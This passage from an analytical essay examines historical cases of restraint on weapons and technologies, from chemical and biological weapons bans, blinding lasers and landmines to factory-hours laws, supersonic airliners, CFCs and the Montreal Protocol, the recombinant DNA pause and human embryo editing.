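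Price and Tannenwald also explain the violations, arguing that the taboo grew out of an idea of how "civilised" nations fought one another and that it gave less protection to everyone else. Italy defended its conduct by saying that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. In 1988 the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics that they lived on a "civilized continent" and might see things differently. Countries that Europeans called uncivilised usually also lacked gas, so the two explanations predict the same thing in most of these wars.

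### The 1993 convention and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons, and its inspectors have watched member countries destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. America destroyed the last of its own in July 2023. Armies had bought and maintained these weapons for decades, and each superpower could check that the other was destroying its stockpile.

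Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. *Taboo or not taboo* (Price 2013) argued that the attack was strengthening the ban, because both sides in the war denied responsibility and governments around the world condemned it. *The World's Red Line* (Price 2013) observed that gas had prompted foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 casualties had not. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and handed over its declared stocks.

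That judgment came too early. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the convention's inspectors found that Syrian government forces used sarin again in 2017. They also used chlorine repeatedly. In 2018 Russian operatives used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

Price also thinks that violators strengthen the taboo when they lie. In *Rules of Engagement*, from the American history programme BackStory, he says that governments that refused to admit using gas contributed to the idea that using it was aberrant. Public attitudes have changed since 1915, when Germany defended gas openly. Iraq did not admit using it until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then it said it supported the general ban. But a government may also lie to avoid sanctions or air strikes. The denials show that using gas now has political consequences, though in Syria these were not enough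 to prevent it.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit future research to defence.

Public anger had been growing for several years. In 1967 about 5,000 scientists signed a petition asking for a review of chemical and biological weapons. The next year thousands of sheep died near an army nerve gas testing ground in Utah, and the war in Vietnam made such programmes harder to defend.

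*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) contains declassified papers that show how the criticism reached the president. On 30 April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of the programmes because he expected criticism of them to grow. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, agreed, and the review began four weeks later. Laird's memorandum is unusually good evidence that a debate had influence, because he wrote it privately, with no audience to impress.

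The arguments inside the review were mostly practical. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave his former colleague Kissinger papers arguing that biological weapons were risky to have and of little use to America. The president's scientific advisers recommended giving up all offensive work and destroying the stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, wanted wide publicity for the decision to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy. Nixon liked the publicity too. He had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved this, and thought it would give "our house liberals something to think about".

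Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, fell between the chemical and biological programmes, and Nixon's announcement did not settle whether to keep them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought only one of the toxins in the American programme was worth further research. Nixon gave up toxins as well in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits that decision to Meselson alone. This is probably too generous, because the military wanted to keep so little, but Meselson clearly had influence. He could explain the science, knew Kissinger, and argued in terms of American security.

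Not every expert thought the biological weapons America gave up were useless, which matters because giving up something worthless would not be restraint. A retired head of the American programme had claimed in 1964 that they could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The American debate did not persuade the Soviet Union, which went on to build far more of them. The weapons added little for America mainly because it already had nuclear ones. That made them easy to give up, but the programme had run for more than 25 years without anyone in government drawing this conclusion, and officials examined the weapons' value only because of public criticism.

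### The Soviet programme

Nixon's decision also helped along the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The earlier Geneva Protocol had banned only their use. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union had interpreted the Protocol as a promise not to use the weapons first and had carried on developing them. The new convention banned that development too, but it had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

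The Soviet Union began massively expanding its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The programme became the largest and most sophisticated of its kind that any country has run. Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of it with Raymond Zilinskas, described 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives as *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The sites belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

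In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the site, but Meselson, a leading expert who had pressed for the ban, found the Soviet explanation plausible and said so for years. In 1992 he led a team to the city, and its work showed that the victims had breathed in anthrax carried on the wind from the site. His long mistake suggests that governments could hardly rely on outside experts in place of inspections.

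Britain and America formally accused the Soviet Union in May 1990. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official of Biopreparat, brought the Soviets' written denial to the foreign ministry. The deputy minister, Victor Karpov, told him, "And I know that none of what is written here is true." The exchange appears in a presentation on the Soviet programme from CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

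Suspicion that the Americans were cheating may have helped to keep the Soviet programme going, but there is little sign that American honesty would have prevented it. The suspicion had some basis, since the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks that revelations of this sort probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme, but a Senate committee exposed the stock only in 1975, after the expansion had begun. American intelligence had also run a disinformation campaign about American programmes. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists and concluded that the campaign had not affected the decision to break the treaty.

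This case gives the strongest support to the claim that agreements without verification fail. Its signature on the ban, the norm against biological weapons and its rival's good example did not restrain the Soviet government. The weapons programme continued under Russia into the 1990s, even though President Yeltsin had admitted to it in 1992.

The case gives much less support to the claim that whoever holds back alone is at a serious disadvantage. America could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so a matching arsenal would not have made it much safer. Germ weapons are also far cheaper than nuclear ones. If America had gone on improving them and treating them as legitimate, poorer countries would have had a reason and a way to threaten it. The Soviet Union spent heavily on germ weapons that it never used in war and that accidentally killed some of its own citizens. America was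 better off holding back whatever the Soviet Union did, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma.

One weakness of that reply is that America did not know the size of the Soviet programme until defectors described it, beginning in 1989. If war had broken out before then, America might have faced weapons it had barely prepared for. It was sensible to hold back from offensive weapons, but America should not have trusted the treaty.

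Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States abandoned the talks in 2001. The Bush administration doubted that inspectors could detect cheating and worried that they might expose defensive research and companies' secrets. The doubt was reasonable, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, but abandoning the talks left the convention weak.

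### Blinding lasers

Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them to blind soldiers in war. Lawyers and diplomats had discussed a ban for more than a decade, but it came quickly in the end. The International Committee of the Red Cross had long argued for a ban, and Sweden had proposed adding one to the 1980 United Nations convention on particularly cruel weapons.

By 1995 Inter Press Service had reported warnings that eight countries, including America, Russia and China, were researching blinding lasers. Several were close to selling or issuing them. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) describes how a Chinese state company exhibited one at an arms fair in the Philippines that spring and advertised injuring eyesight as a main use. On 31 August the American government approved a contract for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser.

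Human Rights Watch had begun its own campaign in May by exposing ten American laser programmes, many previously unknown to the public. An army legal review it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act showed that the rifle-mounted laser could burn out people's retinas from up to 3,000 feet away and that the army intended it to do so, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Human Rights Watch also found that the armed services seemed largely unaware of one another's laser projects and that the defence secretary's office had no overview of them.

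The Pentagon was already reviewing its laser policy after the army sent three experimental lasers to Somalia in January. In September the Pentagon publicly opposed weapons designed to blind people permanently, and in October it cancelled the rifle-mounted laser. Governments meeting in Vienna adopted the ban on 13 October, six weeks after the contract for the prototypes.

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids countries to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not forbid research or production, and armies may still use lasers to aim weapons or damage enemy equipment, even if they blind someone by accident. Armies therefore kept the uses they valued most. The ban also protected their own troops from blindness, which soldiers especially fear, according to a military psychologist quoted by the Red Cross.

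The contract and the Chinese sales display are good evidence that at least some buyers wanted these weapons, so states weren't just agreeing to give up something useless. Campaigners publicised a programme that few officials had examined as a whole, shortly before it would have had manufacturers, budget holders and trained users with reasons to defend it. Human Rights Watch later said that other arguments also moved governments, including the danger that the weapons would spread and the Martens Clause, an old rule of international law under which new weapons are judged by the principles of humanity and the public conscience. Thirty years later, there is no confirmed case of an army adopting such lasers as a regular weapon against soldiers' eyes.

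### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines were different because armies had relied on them for decades. They are cheap, and they slow an attacker who has more troops. They also stay in the ground after a war and kill farmers and children.

United Nations talks on banning landmines had stalled because every country had to agree, and those that used mines most would not. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to leave the UN process and return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Campaigners worked on the text with small and middle-sized countries. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. The convention's members promise never to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", to destroy their stocks within four years, and to clear their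 mined land within ten.

The United States, Russia and China did not join; the United States had wanted an exception for the Korean border. So the convention was mostly an agreement among countries that did not expect to fight each other, which is one reason they could write it so quickly and make it so strict.

The landmine ban still had large practical effects. By 2026, 94 countries had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 members had cleared all their known minefields. The number of countries and territories with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. In 2025 alone, clearance teams removed 115,000 mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Some of this clearance would have happened anyway as wars ended, but governments rarely destroy millions of usable weapons without a treaty.

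The treaty's effect on countries outside it is less certain. Global Rift credits the treaty with creating a norm that led even the major powers to largely avoid mines for years. America mostly avoided them, but Russia used them in Chechnya, and India and Pakistan laid huge numbers along their border in 2001–02.

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise largely to Myanmar, which is outside the treaty and where both sides in a civil war lay mines, and to Syria, where civilians were returning to land that was already mined. The total is therefore a poor measure of how well the treaty's members are keeping their promises.

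The clearest setback is the loss of five members, which all border Russia and gave its growing military threat as their reason for leaving. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025), and each withdrawal took effect six months later. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, and *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) criticises its plan to buy a million more.

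These governments had heard the moral argument and accepted it when war seemed unlikely. Keeping the promise later seemed more dangerous because Russia, which had never agreed to give up mines, was using them on a large scale in Ukraine. In the Second World War, each side had a reason to comply with the ban on gas, since the other would have retaliated with gas, but Estonia's compliance with the Ottawa Convention gave Russia no reason to stop using mines.

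Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. Its border is short and lies in the Arctic, so mines may matter less to its defence, but the Norwegian government also argued that leaving would weaken the stigma on the weapon. The treaty still had 162 member countries in late 2026.

The convention's negotiators foresaw that governments might want to leave in a crisis, so a member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine, where mines and other explosives may contaminate almost a quarter of the land, therefore could not leave while at war. It announced instead that it was "suspending" the treaty, which Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls unlawful. America had already begun supplying it with anti-personnel mines in 2024.

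## Factory hours, supersonic airliners, CFCs and gene editing: limits on civil technologies

The countries that left the landmine treaty feared a Russian invasion. Holding back from a civil technology seldom carries that kind of risk, but a country can lose exports, a company can lose customers, and a scientist can miss a discovery. British mill-owners were already arguing in the 1830s that shorter working hours would lose them business to competitors.

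### Factory hours

Cotton was Britain's largest export industry, and much of its workforce was very young. *The State of British Manufacturing Industry*, an 1860 article, describes how parish officials had apprenticed pauper children to mill-owners, who spent as little as possible on keeping them and got as much work out of them as they could. Parliament passed the first factory law in 1802 to protect these apprentices. The law left enforcement to unpaid local visitors, and most mills ignored it.

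In 1830 Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land agent, compared children working in mills to slaves, while Britain was debating whether to abolish slavery in its colonies. Two years later a parliamentary committee heard former mill children describe how overseers had beaten them to keep them awake. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under thirteen to eight hours a day and those under eighteen to twelve. It also provided for four government inspectors.

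Campaigners wanted a ten-hour working day for everyone under eighteen. A mill could hardly run without its younger workers, so the limit would in practice have shortened the day for adults too. Nassau Senior, one of the best-known economists in Britain, toured the Manchester cotton district in 1837 and wrote to the government opposing the limit. In these letters, which he published that year as *Letters on the Factory Act*, he argued that a mill made its whole net profit in the last hour of the day.

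Senior imagined a manufacturer with £100,000, of which £80,000 had gone into the mill and its machines and £20,000 paid for cotton, coal and wages. The mill ran for an average of eleven and a half hours a day, or 23 half-hours, and produced goods worth £115,000 a year. Each half-hour of the working day therefore produced £5,000 a year. Senior assigned the first twenty half-hours to replacing the £100,000 and the next one to wear and outdated machinery. The last two, worth £10,000, were the owner's net profit. He concluded that if Parliament cut the working day by an hour, the net profit would vanish, and if it cut an hour and a half, nothing would be left to cover wear and outdated machinery either.

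Senior mistakenly shortened the working day in his calculation without reducing the costs. A mill that runs for fewer hours spins less cotton. By his own account, the mill recovered the £20,000 from sales and spent it again every two months or so, which makes about £100,000 a year on materials and wages. If that spending falls in line with the hours, the figures change considerably.

| | 11½ hours | 10½ hours, Senior's method | 10½ hours, with lower running costs |
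|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £115,000 | £105,000 | £105,000 |
| Cotton, coal and wages | £100,000 | £100,000 | £91,300 |
| Wear and outdated machinery | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Net profit | £10,000 | £0 | £8,700 |

The profit falls by 13 percent instead of disappearing. It would fall further if the owner paid the same wages for the shorter day. If wages were a quarter of the running costs, for example, the profit would be about £6,500. Owners had reason to resist that loss, but it would not have closed the mills.

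Senior made a similar mistake in the other direction. He thought that a thirteen-hour day would more than double the net profit, but he counted the £2,600 for extra cotton and wages only once, when the mill would have had to spend it about five times a year. With the full cost included, the profit rises by only about a fifth. Marx ridiculed Senior's last-hour argument at length in *Capital Volume One*, published thirty years later, and made the same basic objection, that a shorter day also uses up less cotton and machinery.

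Senior also made an argument about foreign competition that didn't depend entirely on this arithmetic. Mills abroad ran for thirteen hours or more a day, and Britain sold three quarters of its output to foreign customers. A group of leading spinners estimated that a ten-hour day would raise prices by 16 percent. Foreign mills would then win customers and become even cheaper as they produced more, while British mills would become more expensive as they produced less. Senior thought Britain could never win back a market lost this way, and he called a ten-hour law "utterly ruinous". He said even Leonard Horner, the inspector for Manchester, expected a ten-hour day to have fatal consequences.

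The owners objected to the inspectors as well. Horner wanted his assistants to have free access to every part of a mill, and wanted to stop magistrates with an interest in mills from judging factory cases. Owners told Senior that workers would bring their grievances to the assistants and discipline would collapse. One was preparing to move to the Tyrol if the proposal passed. Yet all but two of the owners Senior met accepted the eight-hour limit for young children, only four years after it became law. They mostly complained about paperwork and about fines when a child stayed a few minutes too long.

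Parliament gave the assistants their access in 1844, and in 1847 it passed a ten-hour day for women and for workers under eighteen. Some owners kept their mills running longer by employing these workers in shifts. An 1850 law closed most of that loophole by fixing the hours between which these workers could work, in exchange for a slightly longer week of sixty hours. That averages ten hours a day, an hour and a half less than in 1837, which is the cut that Senior had expected to eliminate even the gross profit.

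Over the next ten years the British cotton industry nearly doubled both the raw cotton it used and the value of its exports. This growth refutes the prediction that shorter hours would ruin the industry, but it doesn't prove that they cost nothing, because faster machines, cheaper transport and freer trade explain much of it. More direct evidence comes from Robert Gardner, a Preston mill-owner who cut the day from twelve hours to eleven in 1844. Marx cites an inspector's report that after a year Gardner was getting the same output at the same cost, and his workers were earning as much as before. Marx's explanation was that they worked harder and more steadily, which offset some of the benefit of the extra rest.

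Motives other than compassion also helped the laws pass. The economist Howard Marvel argued in *Factory Regulation* (1977) that the 1833 Act suited large owners with steam engines because it did more harm to rivals with water wheels, which had to run long hours whenever the river was high enough. In 1847 a slump had already put many mills on short time, and many landowners in Parliament were angry with the manufacturers for helping to end the tariffs on imported grain. These circumstances help explain why the ten-hour law passed when it did, but not why it was on the agenda. The campaign for it had lasted more than fifteen years, and earlier slumps in that period had not led to its passage.

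Some owners wanted a law because they could not afford to act alone. John Fielden, who took the 1847 bill through the House of Commons, ran one of the largest cotton firms in the country. Twenty-six pottery firms, including Wedgwood, asked the government in 1863 to restrict child labour in their industry, because competition prevented them from restricting it by agreement.

A national law could not bind foreign competitors. The governments that founded the International Labour Organization in 1919 wrote in the preamble to its constitution that a nation that fails to adopt humane conditions of labour is "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve their own. The organisation's first convention set an eight-hour day in industry. France and Italy ratified it on condition that certain competitors did too, and Britain never ratified it. Most industrial countries nevertheless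 shortened the working day through their own laws and bargaining with unions, as Britain had done before any international agreement.

### The American supersonic airliner

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. The Soviet Union was soon developing a rival, the Tupolev Tu-144. Najeeb Halaby, the head of the American aviation agency, warned President Kennedy that if the United States did not build its own, it would lose 50,000 jobs and its airlines would have to buy foreign aircraft. In June 1963 Pan Am, the leading American international airline, took options on Concorde. Kennedy announced an American supersonic programme the next day. Boeing won the contract to design an aircraft larger and faster than Concorde, and the government paid most of the cost.

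An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground beneath it, which people hear as a bang. For six months in 1964, the US government had jets fly supersonically over Oklahoma City, usually eight times a day, to find out how residents would react. By the end, about a quarter of those surveyed said they could never learn to live with the noise. In 1967 the Harvard physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, and environmental groups soon joined the campaign. They argued that it was unfair for millions on the ground to put up with the noise so that a few travellers could save some hours. By 1970 scientists were also warning that exhaust high in the atmosphere might change the climate or damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

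Many economists opposed the aircraft for another reason. Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, who rarely agreed, both thought that private companies would pay for it if it were a good investment. A committee of President Nixon's officials reviewed the project in 1969 and was mostly unfavourable, but Nixon backed it because he wanted America to stay ahead in air transport.

In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted narrowly to stop funding the supersonic airliner, and the Senate agreed by 51 votes to 46. A new rule had just made it much easier to record how each House member voted on amendments, so campaigners could tell voters where their representatives stood on the aircraft. The House reversed its decision in May, but by then Boeing was saying a restart would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate refused.

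When America gave up its supersonic airliner, Boeing laid off thousands of workers, but the rivals who carried on did worse, at least commercially. The Soviet Tu-144 crashed at the Paris air show in 1973 and carried passengers for only seven months, in 1977 and 1978. British and French factories built 20 Concordes, of which 14 entered airline service. Pan Am gave up its options to buy Concordes in 1973, and only the British and French national airlines ever bought any. The two governments never recovered the development cost of well over £1 billion. Concorde flew until 2003, while Boeing dominated long-distance travel with the slower 747.

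Cost can explain only part of the American cancellation, because Britain and France faced the same kind of costs and went ahead. Britain's new government wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964, but the treaty with France had no exit clause and ministers feared an expensive lawsuit, so the agreement kept both countries building it. In America, Congress could cancel the country's airliner project on its own, and the campaigners gave it a reason to scrutinise a programme that three presidents had supported.

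The noise also weakened the economic case for the aircraft. An airliner that may not fly supersonically over land loses most of the world's routes, and such a ban was expected because people on the ground objected to the noise. The United States imposed one in 1973. The ethical debate therefore caused part of the economic problem that killed the project. The evidence supports only a rough judgment. I think the votes in Congress were close enough for the campaign to have decided them, but the aircraft would probably have survived the campaign if fuel had been cheap and the market large.

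The economics of supersonic travel may yet change. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, and the American start-up Boom Supersonic is developing a smaller airliner that it hopes to fly without an audible boom reaching the ground.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

The dispute over supersonic exhaust had made chemists think about what else might damage ozone. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators, foam and aerosol cans, as a much more common threat. Industry liked CFCs because they did not burn, poison people or react with anything. Because they were so unreactive, nothing destroyed them near the ground. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the ozone layer over decades, where ultraviolet light would break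 them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, an American company and the largest maker of CFCs, called for more research and promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols, some manufacturers then switched to other propellants, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from nearly all aerosol cans. Canada, Norway and Sweden passed similar bans, but the main European producers did not. The ban cost America little, since the usual replacements were cheaper. It achieved less than campaigners had hoped, because CFC use in refrigeration, foam and electronics kept growing worldwide.

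Further limits on CFCs would have been harder for the United States to bear alone. American producers complained that they had already given up a market their European competitors had kept. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some Europeans suspected the United States of using an environmental scare to help its companies sell substitutes.

DuPont had stopped most of its work on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. By 1986, British scientists had reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and an environmental group had sued the American government and obtained a deadline for deciding on further rules. DuPont also knew by then that substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal. That year the company came out in favour of international limits. If it was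 going to face rules at home, it was better off with rules that covered its competitors too.

DuPont still resisted a complete ban. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told a group of senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Eleven days later a large scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over much of the Northern Hemisphere, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Commercial interest can explain why DuPont preferred a treaty to a national law, but its commercial interests did not change during March. The new evidence and the promise it had made in 1975 better explain the timing.

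The American government had less reason than DuPont to fear acting alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official estimates in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). If the United States had made the planned cuts and nobody else had, it would have spent about $21 billion and gained about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. If every country had taken part, it would have gained more than twice as much. The United States therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma. These totals depend heavily on the value that officials put on a life, but the gap between costs and benefits is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

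Poorer countries, which had hardly begun to buy refrigerators, had more to lose. The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted on 16 September 1987, gave them ten extra years to comply and restricted trade with any country that stayed out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later had to stop selling to them too. They also agreed to stop importing goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. In 1990 they added a fund, paid for by the richer members, to cover poorer members' extra costs of switching away from CFCs.

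To see why these measures work, suppose that replacing CFCs would cost a country's industry 10, and that the country earns 30 from exporting goods that contain CFCs. Without trade measures, it saves 10 by staying out of the agreement, whatever other countries do. With trade measures, staying out still saves 10, but the country loses its sales of those goods to every country that has joined. If the fund pays 8 of the 10, joining costs only 2.

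| Share of the export market inside the treaty | Gain from staying out, no trade measures | With trade measures | With trade measures and the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 10 | 4 | −4 |
| 70 percent | 10 | −11 | −19 |
| 90 percent | 10 | −17 | −25 |

With trade measures alone, a country no longer gains by staying out of the Montreal Protocol once a third of the market has joined, and each new member makes staying out worse for the rest. To keep the treaty from starting too small, the negotiators also had it take effect only when countries responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. China and India, which stayed out in 1987, joined within two years of the agreement on a fund to help developing countries comply.

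The first version of the protocol only halved the use of CFCs. As the evidence grew and substitutes arrived, members tightened it until rich countries had to end almost all use by 1996. Every country eventually joined. In 2016, members extended it to CFC replacements that don't harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. This should prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to an estimate in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

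Governments report their own CFC production, but outsiders can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that one of the main CFCs was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the excess to eastern China, where manufacturers had been illegally making the chemical for foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. This verification needs instruments in the right places, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing.

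Every four years, scientists assess the state of the ozone layer for the treaty's members. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 assessment projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). The 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). Because weather affects the hole from year to year, the long decline in chlorine is better evidence that the treaty works than the size of the hole in a single year.

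The protocol exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, and some of these chemicals leak. According to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. A colleague called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest work until they understood the dangers better.

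No one is known to have broken the moratorium. It lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They also agreed to keep avoiding the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, turned the agreement into detailed rules.

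The scientists gave up little by agreeing to the pause. It was short and covered only some experiments, and hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. Most of the researchers also depended on a few public funders, which could stop funding anyone who ignored the rules. Participants at the meeting mostly left aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, where agreement would have been much harder.

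The race to make human insulin was a tougher test. People with diabetes relied on insulin from pigs and cattle, and three American teams were competing to make bacteria produce the human kind. The NIH rules treated human genes as especially risky. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard team had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research centre, where it failed because of contamination. At the University of California, San Francisco, researchers used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved DNA, and a Senate committee questioned them about the episode.

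Genentech, a start-up founded in 1976, won the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Its scientists and their partners at the City of Hope medical centre built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and the rules on synthetic DNA were much lighter. As a private company, Genentech was not bound by the NIH rules in any case, although it said it would follow them. Its bacteria produced human insulin in August 1978, and the drug reached the market in 1982.

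The rules affected how scientists ran the race and which method won, but they did not stop it. The NIH soon began relaxing them, starting in 1978, and Congress dropped several bills that would have bound private companies. Most biologists said that experiments had shown the risks to be smaller than they had feared, and decades of use without a known epidemic support that view. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that pressure from industry and fear of foreign competition mattered at least as much as new evidence. Both probably contributed. A precaution against an unknown risk should be relaxed if the risk turns out to be small, so it is hard to tell from the relaxation alone whether competition weakened the rules.

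### Editing human embryos

The question that Asilomar had put aside came back after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for changing DNA. Doctors now use it to treat sickle cell disease by making changes that patients do not pass on to their children, but a child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. An international summit of scientists declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society had broadly agreed on the use.

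In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Antonio Regalado, who broke the story in *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018), quoted an ethics statement in which He's team described an "ever more competitive global pursuit" of gene editing and hoped to stand out in it. The chance to be first can therefore tempt someone to break a norm that nearly everyone else accepts.

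But He Jiankui didn't gain the advantage he wanted. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, including many in China, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime. No rival laboratory rushed to catch up, although the override argument predicts that some would. The norm failed to stop one person, but it affected how governments and other scientists treated him.

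Every year for roughly a decade, the United States Congress has added an amendment of about a hundred words to its spending bills. It stops the drug regulator from considering any trial that involves edited embryos, which makes it effectively illegal to start a pregnancy with one. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) quotes Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, saying that the amendment has "held a line". Patents add another barrier, because the Broad Institute, which licenses several leading forms of CRISPR, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes in people.

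Investors began to test that limit in 2025. That August, NPR (2025) interviewed Cathy Tie, whose company, then called the Manhattan Project, was the first to announce publicly that it planned to make gene-edited babies. Renamed Manhattan Genomics, it closed in March 2026 after a quarrel between its founders, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that Origin was testing its technology on cells in New York. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has invested in a competitor, Preventive. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) reported the argument of Preventive's co-founder, Lucas Harrington, that treating sick adults usually can't undo the damage, and that preventive editing, if safe, could be "one of the most important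 health technologies of the century".

These companies could also work in other countries. Undark mentions reports that Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio, which advertises genes for height and intelligence, has considered running trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Origin promises to work only in the United States and to obey the law. But the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal ban. Nobody has tested whether those laws apply to embryos.

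Embryo editing is not ready for clinical use, which makes the restraint of the past eight years less impressive than it looks. CRISPR sometimes edits only some of an embryo's cells, and doctors can safely remove only a few cells to check, so they may miss faults in the rest. Newer methods make fewer errors. In a 2026 study described by the Center for Genetics and Society, researchers corrected harmful variants of two genes in human embryos fairly efficiently, but they called clinical use premature. Estimates of the time needed differ widely. At a meeting in Berkeley in 2025, the biotech founder Max Berry said a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. That same year, three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade.

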